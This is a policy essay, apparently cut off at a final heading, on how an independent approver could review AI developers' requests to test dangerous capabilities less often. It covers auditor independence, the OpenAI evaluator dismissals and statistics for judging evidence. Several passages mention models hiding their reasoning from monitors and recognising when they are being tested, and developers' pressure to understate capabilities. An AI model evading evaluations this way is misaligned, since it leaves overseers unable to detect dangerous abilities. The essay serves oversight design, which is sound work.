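Rival developers would make poor approvers. A developer could slow a competitor down by refusing its request, or two developers could save money by approving each other's cuts. Developers would also have to show rivals their unreleased models or test plans, which they have good commercial reasons to keep secret. Rivals' test results could still be used as evidence if someone else made the decision.

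### What each candidate can do today

No body independent of the developers currently has the power to approve or refuse changes in how often they test. Anthropic's board comes closest, since the company needs its approval to change the written framework. But the board is part of the company, and it has no vote on changes to the company's practice that leave the framework as written. The table shows what each body that might fill this role may do about a cut.

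| Candidate | Power over a cut today | Main advantage as an approver | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's board | Consent to changes in the written framework | Can already refuse | Part of the company; no vote on unwritten cuts |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Consultation on changes in the framework | Separate from management; regular briefings | No right to refuse; needs technical advisers |
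| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Consultation | Knows the tests; can answer in days | Leadership can overrule it |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Review; the board can reverse decisions | Authority over management | May hear of a cut after it takes effect |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Review of whether controls work | Outside the company | No right to refuse; no duty to publish |
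| Board committees under the accord | Oversight of how the company fixes problems | Could gain consent through a company's own rules | Duties unclear; accord is voluntary |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Published review | Can see unwritten cuts early | No right to refuse; small team |
| Evaluators in US bills | None, as the bills are not law | Would have a regulator behind them | Anthropic's draft covers only imminent catastrophes |
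| European Commission | Notification, then enforcement | Can fine companies and restrict sales | Acts after the change |
| US and British testing institutes | None; they test by agreement | Can compare several developers | No legal power over schedules |
| Industry standards body | None; a proposal | Could set one minimum for all developers | Slow; members could leave |
| Rival developers | None | Expertise | Gain or lose from the decision |

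## Keeping the approver free of commercial pressure

A developer that cannot overrule its approver may still be able to influence it. Suppose a developer wants to skip its 1 April tests and needs consent from an evaluation firm whose contract ends in June. The developer doesn't have to threaten the firm, because the firm's managers already know that the developer wants to skip the tests and that it will decide whether to renew their contract.

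An approver can come under pressure from the people who appoint it, pay it, can dismiss it or might give it its next contract, and from what it owns. A developer can also limit what the approver sees or publishes. Protecting against one of these problems does not fix the others. An approver with a guaranteed income, for instance, will still make poor decisions if it sees only the records the developer picks out.

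### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence that these arrangements change what auditors report comes from a two-year trial with Gujarat's environmental regulator, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire and pay an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, for about a day each, and reports its measurements to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Even so, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical plant cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably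 not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four features:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
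4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also re-checked some plants that had hired their own auditors, so the researchers could compare the two systems.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the new system |
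|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | 5% |
| Airborne-particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne-particle readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors hired by the plants apparently invented many readings in this range, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

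Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the pool paid them. The improvement therefore did not come from more honest firms joining the trial.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower at plants under the new system than at the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

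Duflo and colleagues tested the four features as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time. The researchers also warn that the benefits might fade after two years, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

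### What would work in a much smaller market

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and about 40 audit firms. AI has a handful of frontier developers and a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

The central pool would be the easiest feature to copy. Developers would pay a fixed levy into a fund run by someone else, and the approver would earn the same whether it approved or refused a reduction in evaluation frequency. With so few developers, the fund would depend heavily on each one. If six paid equal shares and one left, the fund would lose a sixth of its income, so the levy would have to be compulsory or developers would have to commit to paying it for several years.

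The approver's pay should not depend on the number of tests either. A firm that sells evaluations would lose work whenever it approved a cut, and developers could fairly complain that it had a reason to refuse.

Random assignment would be harder because an evaluator needs time to learn how a developer builds and tests its models, and changing evaluators every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex fields such as financial auditing. An outside body could randomly select an AI developer's approver for a three-year term from the organisations without a conflict of interest. If only two organisations qualified, the developer could try to please both, but it still could not choose the more lenient one.

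Re-checks work well for facts, because a second team can repeat a test or find out how many days the testers had. It is harder to check a judgment that half-yearly tests are good enough, because whether it is right cannot be measured directly. One method would be to run some of the dropped tests anyway, at random times and with money from the fund. If they kept revealing abilities that the remaining tests had missed, the approver had been too lenient. An approver might make only five decisions a year. If each had a 20% chance of a re-check, about one year in three would pass without any, so it would be better to re-check them all.

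Tying the approver's pay to its accuracy is the least suitable feature. Models cross dangerous thresholds too rarely to give a fair measure of the approver's work, and a bonus for avoiding missed dangers would reward the approver for refusing every request to evaluate less often.

AI might have an advantage over other fields in having only a few auditors, since each then has more to lose from a reputation for leniency. However, Duflo and colleagues note that recent American experience suggests this incentive does not keep reporting reliable without a regulator's oversight.

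### Appointment, dismissal and the next contract

AI developers generally choose their own evaluators, and will also choose their auditors under the White House accord. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, wrote that developers may bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. That is reasonable advice for a company that wants an extra opinion, but it would not work for an approver, because a developer could avoid asking when it expected a refusal.

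Anthropic has a stricter procedure for choosing the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers. The Trust can reject a reviewer it considers too friendly, but it can choose only from candidates the company proposes. An approver would be more independent if the trustees or a body outside the company drew up the list.

A developer that hires an approver on short contracts hardly needs the power to dismiss it, because the developer can decline to renew. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo's team will work inside the company for four months and that Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks. OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a second engagement, of about eight weeks, in early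 2027. Nothing suggests that Transluce will soften its findings, but an approver on similar terms would have to refuse a client's request to evaluate less often while hoping for that client's next contract.

Appointing the approver for a long term that the developer can neither shorten nor renew would remove most of the commercial pressure. Only an outside body should be able to dismiss the approver, and only for misconduct or incapacity. The approver's staff would still need jobs afterwards, so they should have to wait, perhaps two years, before working for a developer whose requests they had judged.

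Evaluators have little power to insist on good terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

SecureBio's work on OpenAI's Astra model shows how this imbalance can shorten testing. OpenAI agreed to give the nonprofit five business days before release, but SecureBio reported that it received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, says that at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time. It was able to disclose the problem, which is more than many evaluators do, but it could not delay the release.

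### Money and personal ties

Anthropic's rules for the reviewers of its Risk Reports are a useful starting point for rules on who can be an approver. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them in the organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people can have a relative, romantic partner or housemate at the company. Anthropic also wants reviewers who have reasons to be candid, and says a team would be unsuitable if it relied "entirely" on work from AI companies for its income, standing and success.

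"Entirely" is a weak test, because an organisation that earned 80% of its income from AI companies would pass it but could hardly afford to lose them. An approver's rules could instead limit the share of its income that comes from all developers combined, excluding the levy, to a figure such as 5%.

The rules are also better at excluding shareholders than business partners. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it could still lose valuable business if it displeased Anthropic. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not mention the potential conflict.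 An approver should have no other business with the developer, even if that business would provide only a small part of the approver's income.

An evaluator can benefit from AI companies without receiving a fee. METR does not take payment from them, but it works with their unreleased models and uses some of their products without paying for all the computing power. It has acknowledged that this encourages a cordial relationship. METR has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company staff. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the need for a person's skills against possible bias. An approver could avoid relying on companies' goodwill for computing and model access by paying for its computing from the central fund and having a legal or contractual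 right to see the models it needs.

The prospect of selling the firm could influence an approver's owners more than any fee. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, makes tools for examining how AI models work internally. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence, but an approver's owners should not have to resist such a large offer from a company whose requests they judge. A public body or a nonprofit would avoid this problem because it has no shareholders.

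Some personal ties between approvers and developers are unavoidable. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. A sensible rule would exclude anyone with current shares in the developer, close relationships there or a recent job there, and require everyone else to declare past ties. Excluding everyone who has ever worked with a developer would leave the approver with few people who understood the tests.

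### Access and publication

A developer could also influence the approver's decision by controlling what the approver learns. If the managers who want to skip the April tests choose which staff the approver may interview, they can leave out a tester who thinks skipping them is a mistake.

OpenAI's November agreements give it some control of this kind. The company promised assessors access to some of the resources its researchers have, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI also approves individual members of the assessors' teams in many cases.

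If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with them. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticised both limits in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), arguing that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

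METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. An approver would need the same right and would be better placed than an evaluator to insist on it. If a developer won't share a test plan, an evaluator can only complain in its report, while an approver can refuse the cut until it sees the plan.

Control over publication can protect a developer from embarrassment and hide an approver's leniency. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations and gave up any veto over METR's findings.

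OpenAI set out its own position in September 2026, in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*, reports that the document contains seven principles for how assessments should run. OpenAI wants assessors to challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions. They would examine, among other things, its safety cases and whether its staff had kept to the conditions in them. Developers could ask for redactions and would get time to fix problems before an assessor published its findings.

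The approver should be able to publish each request, along with its decision and reasons, on the day it decides, leaving out only details that would reveal trade secrets or help someone misuse a model. Delaying publication to allow time for a fix makes sense when an assessor finds a way around a model's safeguards, since publishing immediately could help attackers. There is much less reason to delay publishing a decision about a testing schedule.

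Apollo's agreement with OpenAI gives it fairly good protection against redactions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The terms are stricter about what OpenAI employees tell Apollo, which Apollo cannot publish unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

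This rule guards against publishing rumours, but an approver must be able to act on what it hears in conversation before anyone confirms it. If a tester reported that the last round had taken five days instead of 20, the approver could demand the records and keep the old schedule until it received them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees won't tell an outsider much if they think they could be fired for it. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute partly about what staff may tell outside evaluators.

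Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR had hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, to help analyse the records. On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the story. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing Signal messages with Greenblatt, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

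OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said many of its researchers worked with outside safety organisations. The company told the Journal it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

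The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job", in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible, but said that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and that he had removed company secrets first.

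Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still tell it something he should not. Whatever happened, the dismissals may have made other staff more cautious. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, and he called for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors.

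An approval rule could require the developer and the approver to agree on a list of topics that any employee or outside tester may discuss privately with the approver: test plans, dates, results, working days, elicitation methods and the reasons for a proposed cut. The approver would provide a secure channel for these conversations and keep records of them. The developer could not punish anyone for discussing the listed topics through that channel. This would also protect the developer, because someone who sent secrets by another route could not claim to have been helping the approver.

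Most of these topics are far less sensitive than the model designs at the centre of OpenAI's leak investigation, though the two can overlap. If a new design hides more of a model's reasoning, for example, tests that rely on reading that reasoning become less useful, and the approver needs to know. The developer could usually explain the effect on the tests without revealing the design.

### Whether an independent approver can know enough

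Someone who has never worked for a developer, owns no shares in one and earns nothing from one may know little about how developers test their models, so developers could reasonably object to giving that person the last word. Even experts struggle with limited access. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days in total at OpenAI and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers acknowledged that these agents had significantly worse judgment than human researchers.

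Better access would solve part of the problem. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators and developers understand about a developer's systems. An approver also has a narrower task than those investigators did, and can require the developer to explain how a proposed schedule differs from the baseline.

The approver could gain much of the remaining knowledge through secondment, which means lending staff to another organisation for a fixed period. It could place two or three technical staff with a developer for six months, then bring them back to advise on requests. It could also borrow specialists from developers to explain a test, provided they did not vote. If they voted, the developers would be approving their own requests, much as US aviation regulators let Boeing employees do certification work for them.

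People who spend months inside a company may come to see things as its employees do. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The results of their own trial are more hopeful, because the same audit firms reported more honestly once the incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, so the trial cannot show whether good incentives would keep someone impartial after six months in a developer's office.

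The safest arrangement is to have one group gather the facts and another make the decision. Staff seconded to the developer would report what they had seen, including any reasons to think the reduction in testing was sound. A small panel whose members had never worked inside that developer would then question the seconded staff and the developer's managers before deciding. The panel would know less than the developer about almost every test, but it would be advised by the seconded staff, who had watched the tests being run, and it would have no stake in when the next model shipped.

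## How a request to test less is judged

An approver that is free to refuse a cut in testing still needs a way to tell a sound request from a weak one. No AI developer is subject to such a procedure today, so the rules here are proposals, and their time limits and sample sizes are only illustrations.

### What the developer files

In the earlier example, a developer wants to test for biological-weapons abilities every six months instead of every three. In its application, the developer would name the part of the baseline it wants to change, give its reason and describe the new tests. It would also include evidence of how often the old and new tests catch a dangerous ability, the dates of planned releases, and any objections from its own testers.

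Preparing this evidence takes time from testers who may already be short of it, which could be why the developer wants fewer rounds of testing. A one-page letter would save them the work, but the approver would then have to collect the evidence itself, and it knows the tests less well than the developer does.

### What the developer has to show

The developer should have to show that a cut in testing is sound. If the approver instead had to show that the cut was harmful, it would need evidence that only the developer can produce, and the developer could improve its chances by producing very little. Under this rule, some sound cuts will be rejected because nobody can afford the study that would justify them.

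If the approver had to judge whether the company's models would remain safe under the new schedule, every request would become a dispute about how dangerous the models are. That standard could also distort the evidence. Under Anthropic's previous framework, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause or slow down. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of the framework, writes in *Responsible scaling policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that he felt enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls.

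A narrower standard requires the new schedule to detect dangerous abilities at least as quickly, on average, as the old one. The approver can then compare two detection delays without deciding how much danger is acceptable. It still has to decide how sure it must be that the new schedule is no slower on average, and when the evidence comes from a small study, that choice can determine whether it approves the request.

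### Deadlines and silence

The approver might have 30 working days, or about six weeks, to decide. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, report that auditors can provide limited assurance in six to eight weeks when a new risk needs a quick answer. A two-week limit would push the approver to trust the developer's summary or refuse anything complicated. A six-month limit would do little harm to safety, because the old schedule would stay in force until the decision, but a developer with a good case would have to run two rounds of tests it could have dropped.

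With a 30-day limit, a developer that files in mid-March is too late to move its 1 April tests, so those tests go ahead and the decision affects the July round.

If the approver misses its deadline, the rule could treat its silence as consent or as refusal. ACA-Europe, an association of administrative courts, notes that most legal systems use both approaches. Under the EU's *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), which covers permits for service businesses, silence normally counts as consent. This protects a business from an official who never answers. The directive allows other arrangements where there is an overriding public interest.

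Approving a request automatically when the reviewer does not answer in time suits a permit to open a shop better than a safety check. In *Commission v Belgium* (2001), the Court of Justice of the European Communities considered Belgian environmental rules that granted a permit by default if the second-level authority missed its deadline. The Flemish government said its officials examined every request thoroughly anyway. The court held that default permits were incompatible with European laws requiring prior authorisation, because those laws obliged the authorities to examine each request individually.

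Sign-off has the same purpose, so an approver's silence should count as refusal. Otherwise a developer could win approval for a reduction by filing a long application when the approver was busiest. However, this rule would let a slow or timid approver block sound requests without explaining why. To discourage this, the approver could be required to publish a list of overdue requests, and a substitute panel could take over any request that was 20 working days late. Two other safeguards in the EU directive would also be useful. Authorities must acknowledge an application quickly, stating the deadline and the means of redress, and must promptly tell the applicant if anything is missing.

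### Conditions, expiry and appeal

The approver should be able to attach conditions to its consent, so that it doesn't have to refuse a mostly sound plan over one bad element. But conditions need checking, and an approver that attaches ten to every consent will soon lose track of them.

Each consent should also expire, perhaps after 12 months or when the developer releases a much more capable model, whichever comes first. Gomez and colleagues point out that an audit finding describes controls at one moment and loses relevance as conditions change, and that findings about models become outdated fastest. They cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a 12-month consent would span about three releases. Permanent consent would avoid the work of renewal, but it could leave a developer testing half as often based on evidence about models it no longer uses.

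A developer should be able to appeal a refusal to people who took no part in the decision if it thinks the approver misread the evidence or broke its own procedure. Without an appeal, a plain mistake would stand until the developer could file again. But a complete rehearing would give bad requests a second chance. If two panels each wrongly approved 5% of bad requests, and their mistakes were unrelated, almost 10% of bad requests would get through.

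Outside evaluators who work with the developer should be able to appeal when the approver agrees to a reduction in testing, because if only developers could appeal, appeals could only lead to more reductions. The approver should publish withdrawn requests as well as decided ones. Otherwise a developer that expected a refusal could withdraw its request without the public knowing. Rivals might learn about launch plans from the published requests, so the approver could leave out release dates.

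### A move from three months to six

The developer argues in its application that its quick quarterly tests catch 50% of dangerous abilities and that slower half-yearly tests would catch 90%. If both figures are right, the change would shorten the mean detection delay, since the slower tests would do so if they caught anything over 80%.

The developer supports the 90% figure with a study. A separate team trained a hidden ability into each of 20 models, and testers who did not know what to look for found it in 18.

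Eighteen out of 20 is 90%, but a study this small could easily have produced the same score with a worse test. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. The usual formula works badly here because it gives a range of 77% to 103%, and a test can't catch more than 100% of abilities. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found by simulation that intervals from this formula are usually too narrow for small evaluations. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

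They recommend the Wilson interval for results of this kind, as does *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). If testers find the ability in a share *p* of *n* models, the interval is:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 18 out of 20, it runs from about 0.70 to 0.97. The true rate could therefore be well below the break-even point of 0.80, and the developer has not shown that the slower tests make up for the longer interval. If the testers had found the ability in 72 of 80 models, the score would still be 90%, but the interval would run from about 0.81 to 0.95. That would meet the standard.

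The table shows how many detections the developer would need for the whole interval to lie above 0.80. The last column gives the chance that a test with a true detection rate of 90% would reach that number.

| Models with a planted ability | Detections needed | Chance that a 90% test succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 12% |
| 40 | 37 | 42% |
| 80 | 72 | 59% |
| 200 | 172 | 97% |

A test that catches only 80% would pass between 1% and 3% of the time in studies of these sizes, so the standard is good at stopping bad cuts, but it also stops many good ones. Even with 80 models, a developer whose slower tests are as good as it says would fail about 40% of the time. The developer could fix this by using 200 models, which may be feasible for an automated test but not for a laboratory study with human volunteers.

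The approver should also check the 50% figure, because the developer benefits if its present tests look bad. If the quick tests had found the ability in 10 of the same 20 models, their true detection rate could be between 30% and 70%. At 60%, the slower tests would have to catch 92% to break even, and at 70% no half-yearly test could match the quick ones. Even catching 72 out of 80 is enough only if the approver has good reason to accept the 50% figure. The most trustworthy figure would come from the developer's records from before it wanted the change.

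Three other features of the study matter as much as the arithmetic:

- **Independence of the models.** If the 80 models were ten small variations on each of eight originals, a tester who found the ability in one variation would probably find it in the other nine. The developer would have much less evidence than the number 80 suggests. Bowyer and colleagues show that ordinary intervals are unreliable for grouped data of this kind.
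- **Realism.** A planted ability may be easier to find than one that a model picked up in ordinary training. The team that plants the abilities should be independent of the testers and should try to make them hard to find.
- **Unreported attempts.** Slower tests that catch only 75% of abilities would make the average delay longer, but they would still score at least 18 out of 20 in about 9% of studies. A developer that ran the study three times and filed only its best result would have a one-in-four chance of reporting such a score. It should therefore have to register each study with the approver before starting it, and to file every result.

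### A temporary grant

Eighteen out of 20 makes it likely, but does not prove, that the slower tests are good enough. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian method, which starts from how plausible each detection rate was before the study. If all rates were equally plausible, the result gives an 82% chance that the slower tests catch more than 80% of abilities. An approver that required only that the cut be more likely sound than not would approve it.

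The approver should ask why the developer can't alternate the quick and slow tests. By the developer's own figures, alternating them would find abilities sooner than either schedule alone. If the quick test is largely automated, a shortage of staff is a poor reason to drop it altogether.

If the developer has a good answer, the approver could allow half-yearly tests of older models for 12 months, while the newest model stays on the quarterly schedule. During that year, the developer would plant abilities in another 60 models. If its testers found the planted abilities in at least 54 of those models, the total would be at least 72 out of 80, and the developer could apply for a longer consent. Otherwise, quarterly testing would resume.

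The risk is limited. If the slower tests catch only 70%, the mean delay on the older models rises by about a month until the grant ends. Refusing would avoid that risk but give the developer less time to improve a test that is probably better.

Temporary permission to test less often can become permanent by habit, especially once the quarterly testers have moved to other work. The permission should therefore end automatically unless the approver decides to renew it, and the developer should have to keep enough staff to return to the old schedule.

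### Who decides when there is enough evidence

The developer in this example chose to stop at 20 models, and the approver could ask it to continue to 80. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) modelled how the outcome of such a process depends on who controls when the research stops and who makes the final decision. They had drug approval in mind, but the structure is similar.

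In the model, an applicant pays for research and an evaluator decides whether to approve a proposal. The applicant gains from any approval, while the evaluator gains from approving a good proposal and loses from approving a bad one. Neither knows whether the proposal is good, but both see all the results, so they agree on the probability *q* that it is good. The applicant continues its research while *q* lies between two limits. If *q* falls to the lower limit, the applicant gives up because success has become too unlikely to justify the cost. If *q* rises to the upper limit, the evaluator approves.

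An evaluator that has to decide at once will approve a proposal if the expected gain is at least as large as the expected loss. If approving a good proposal brings a gain *G* and approving a bad one brings a loss *L*, the evaluator approves when *q*, the probability that the proposal is good, is at least *L*/(*G* + *L*). For example, if the loss from a bad cut were four times the gain from a good one, *q* would have to be at least 80%.

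Henry and Ottaviani compare three ways of dividing control:

1. **The applicant controls when research stops.** It can apply only once, and the evaluator has to accept or refuse. The applicant stops as soon as *q* reaches the evaluator's minimum. With a minimum of 80%, the developer in the example would file at 18 out of 20, which puts *q* at 82%, and the approver would consent. The developer would have no reason to test 60 more models, since the results could only lose it the consent.
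2. **The evaluator can always ask for more.** It doesn't pay for the research, so it holds out for stronger evidence. The applicant expects this and gives up sooner when early results are poor, and some good proposals are lost.
3. **The evaluator commits to a standard in advance.** The best standard for it to announce is usually lower than the one it would hold out for if it could keep asking, though no lower than its minimum. The applicant is then willing to continue for longer after disappointing results. Both sides do better than when the evaluator can keep asking for more.

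This is a good reason for the approver to announce the requirement of 72 out of 80 before the study begins and then keep to it. If a developer met the requirement and the approver then asked for 200 models, the approver might get better evidence once, but the next developer would be less likely to start a study.

The model also gives a reason not to make the approver too powerful. If research is free and delay does no harm, an evaluator that commits to a standard achieves the highest possible combined payoff for the two sides. But when research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, the combined payoff is higher if the applicant decides when research stops. The evaluator ignores the applicant's costs and benefits, so it asks for too much evidence, and good proposals fail or arrive late.

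This result has less force for cuts in testing than for new drugs. Delaying a drug can leave patients without treatment, whereas if a cut is delayed, the developer keeps running tests it had already promised. The model's total also gives the applicant's gains the same weight as the evaluator's, but few people would value a developer's savings as much as protection against biological weapons. The model assumes that approval is irreversible and that the applicant can't hide or falsify results. Giving consent an expiry date relaxes the first assumption and makes a mistaken approval less harmful. Studies are registered beforehand because the second assumption may not hold.

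### Approving a method instead of each cut

An approver could avoid judging most requests individually by approving a method for the developer to decide its own cuts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this for many equipment tests at power plants, under a method set out in *Risk-Informed Technical Specifications Initiative 5b* (2007) by the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body. A plant may lengthen the interval between tests if the estimated increase in risk from that change is below one limit and the total increase from all its changes is below another. Before lengthening an interval of six months or less a second time, it normally needs three satisfactory tests in a row. If the longer interval contributes to unsatisfactory results, the plant has to go back to the old one.

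This saves a lot of work. More than 80% of operating US plants had adopted the programme and made more than 270 changes under it, according to NEI's *NRC Grants Plants Flexibility in Maintenance Checks*. The regulator still controls who can use the method. The NRC's *Notice of Availability of Technical Specification Improvement To Relocate Surveillance Frequencies* (2009) requires each plant to document the quality of its risk model and excludes tests triggered by an event rather than run on a schedule.

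A similar method for AI might let a developer test an older model every six months once the developer had found 72 of 80 planted abilities and the model had scored well below every threshold. Together, the developer's cuts to testing could not lengthen the average detection delay in any area of risk by more than, say, two weeks. If a later check found an ability that the reduced tests had missed, the old schedule would return automatically.

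Approving a method is risky because one flaw in it would affect every cut made under it. A plant can estimate how often a valve fails from years of records on similar valves, but nobody has comparable records of how often evaluations miss dangerous abilities. A method that works on this year's models may also fail on next year's if they are better at recognising tests. Approving each cut separately is slower but lets the approver notice such problems case by case. It would make sense to start with individual decisions and, after a few years, approve a method for the kinds of request that had proved routine.

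### Whether developers would promise less

A company that needs permission to reduce its testing may respond by promising fewer tests in the first place. If quarterly tests are easy to adopt but hard to drop, the cautious choice is to promise half-yearly tests and run the additional ones voluntarily.

Karnofsky's account suggests that companies would make less ambitious commitments if loosening them were always condemned. He regarded Anthropic's first framework as a draft to improve on, and was frustrated that many people saw any loosening as dishonourable. Had he seen changes that way, he wrote, he would have pushed for a "very different (and far less ambitious) initial design". He wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every change hard.

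In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible scaling policy v3*, one critic replied that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. This point limits how much testing would be lost if a developer made a smaller promise. A developer that promises four rounds a year and halves them after the first year will run eight rounds in three years. One that promises three a year, but cannot cut them without consent, will run nine. Outsiders can also plan around the smaller promise because they know it will last.

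A developer could still promise only one round of testing a year, or none. The best remedy is a minimum schedule, set by law or by an industry standard, that applies to every developer whatever it promises. The minimum might be too low, however, if developers helped to write it.

Promises with an end date would also help. A developer could offer monthly cyberattack tests for one year and say at the start that it would then return to quarterly tests. The return would not need consent because the developer would have kept its promise. Developers might put short end dates on every promise, which is another reason to have a minimum that does not expire.

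### Tests that have outlived their use

Karnofsky's other worry is that binding commitments can tie a company to measures that no longer help. Staff who think a requirement is unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and the work can take them away from more important problems. In testing, the obvious example of such a measure is a question set that every model now passes.

The rule that lets developers replace a test with a harder one covers the simplest cases. To show that the new test is harder, the developer should run both side by side once and send the approver the results. Each test in the baseline could also have a review date. If the approver could not say at that review what the test still revealed, the developer would have to replace it and would still have to test for that kind of danger.

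Sometimes no better test exists, as Anthropic found in biology. In May 2025 the company turned on stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky says that nine months later it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. An approver could let a developer drop an exhausted test on the condition that, until a better one exists, the developer assumes its models have the dangerous ability and protects them accordingly.

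## Approval of reduced testing in aviation, nuclear power, railways and medicines

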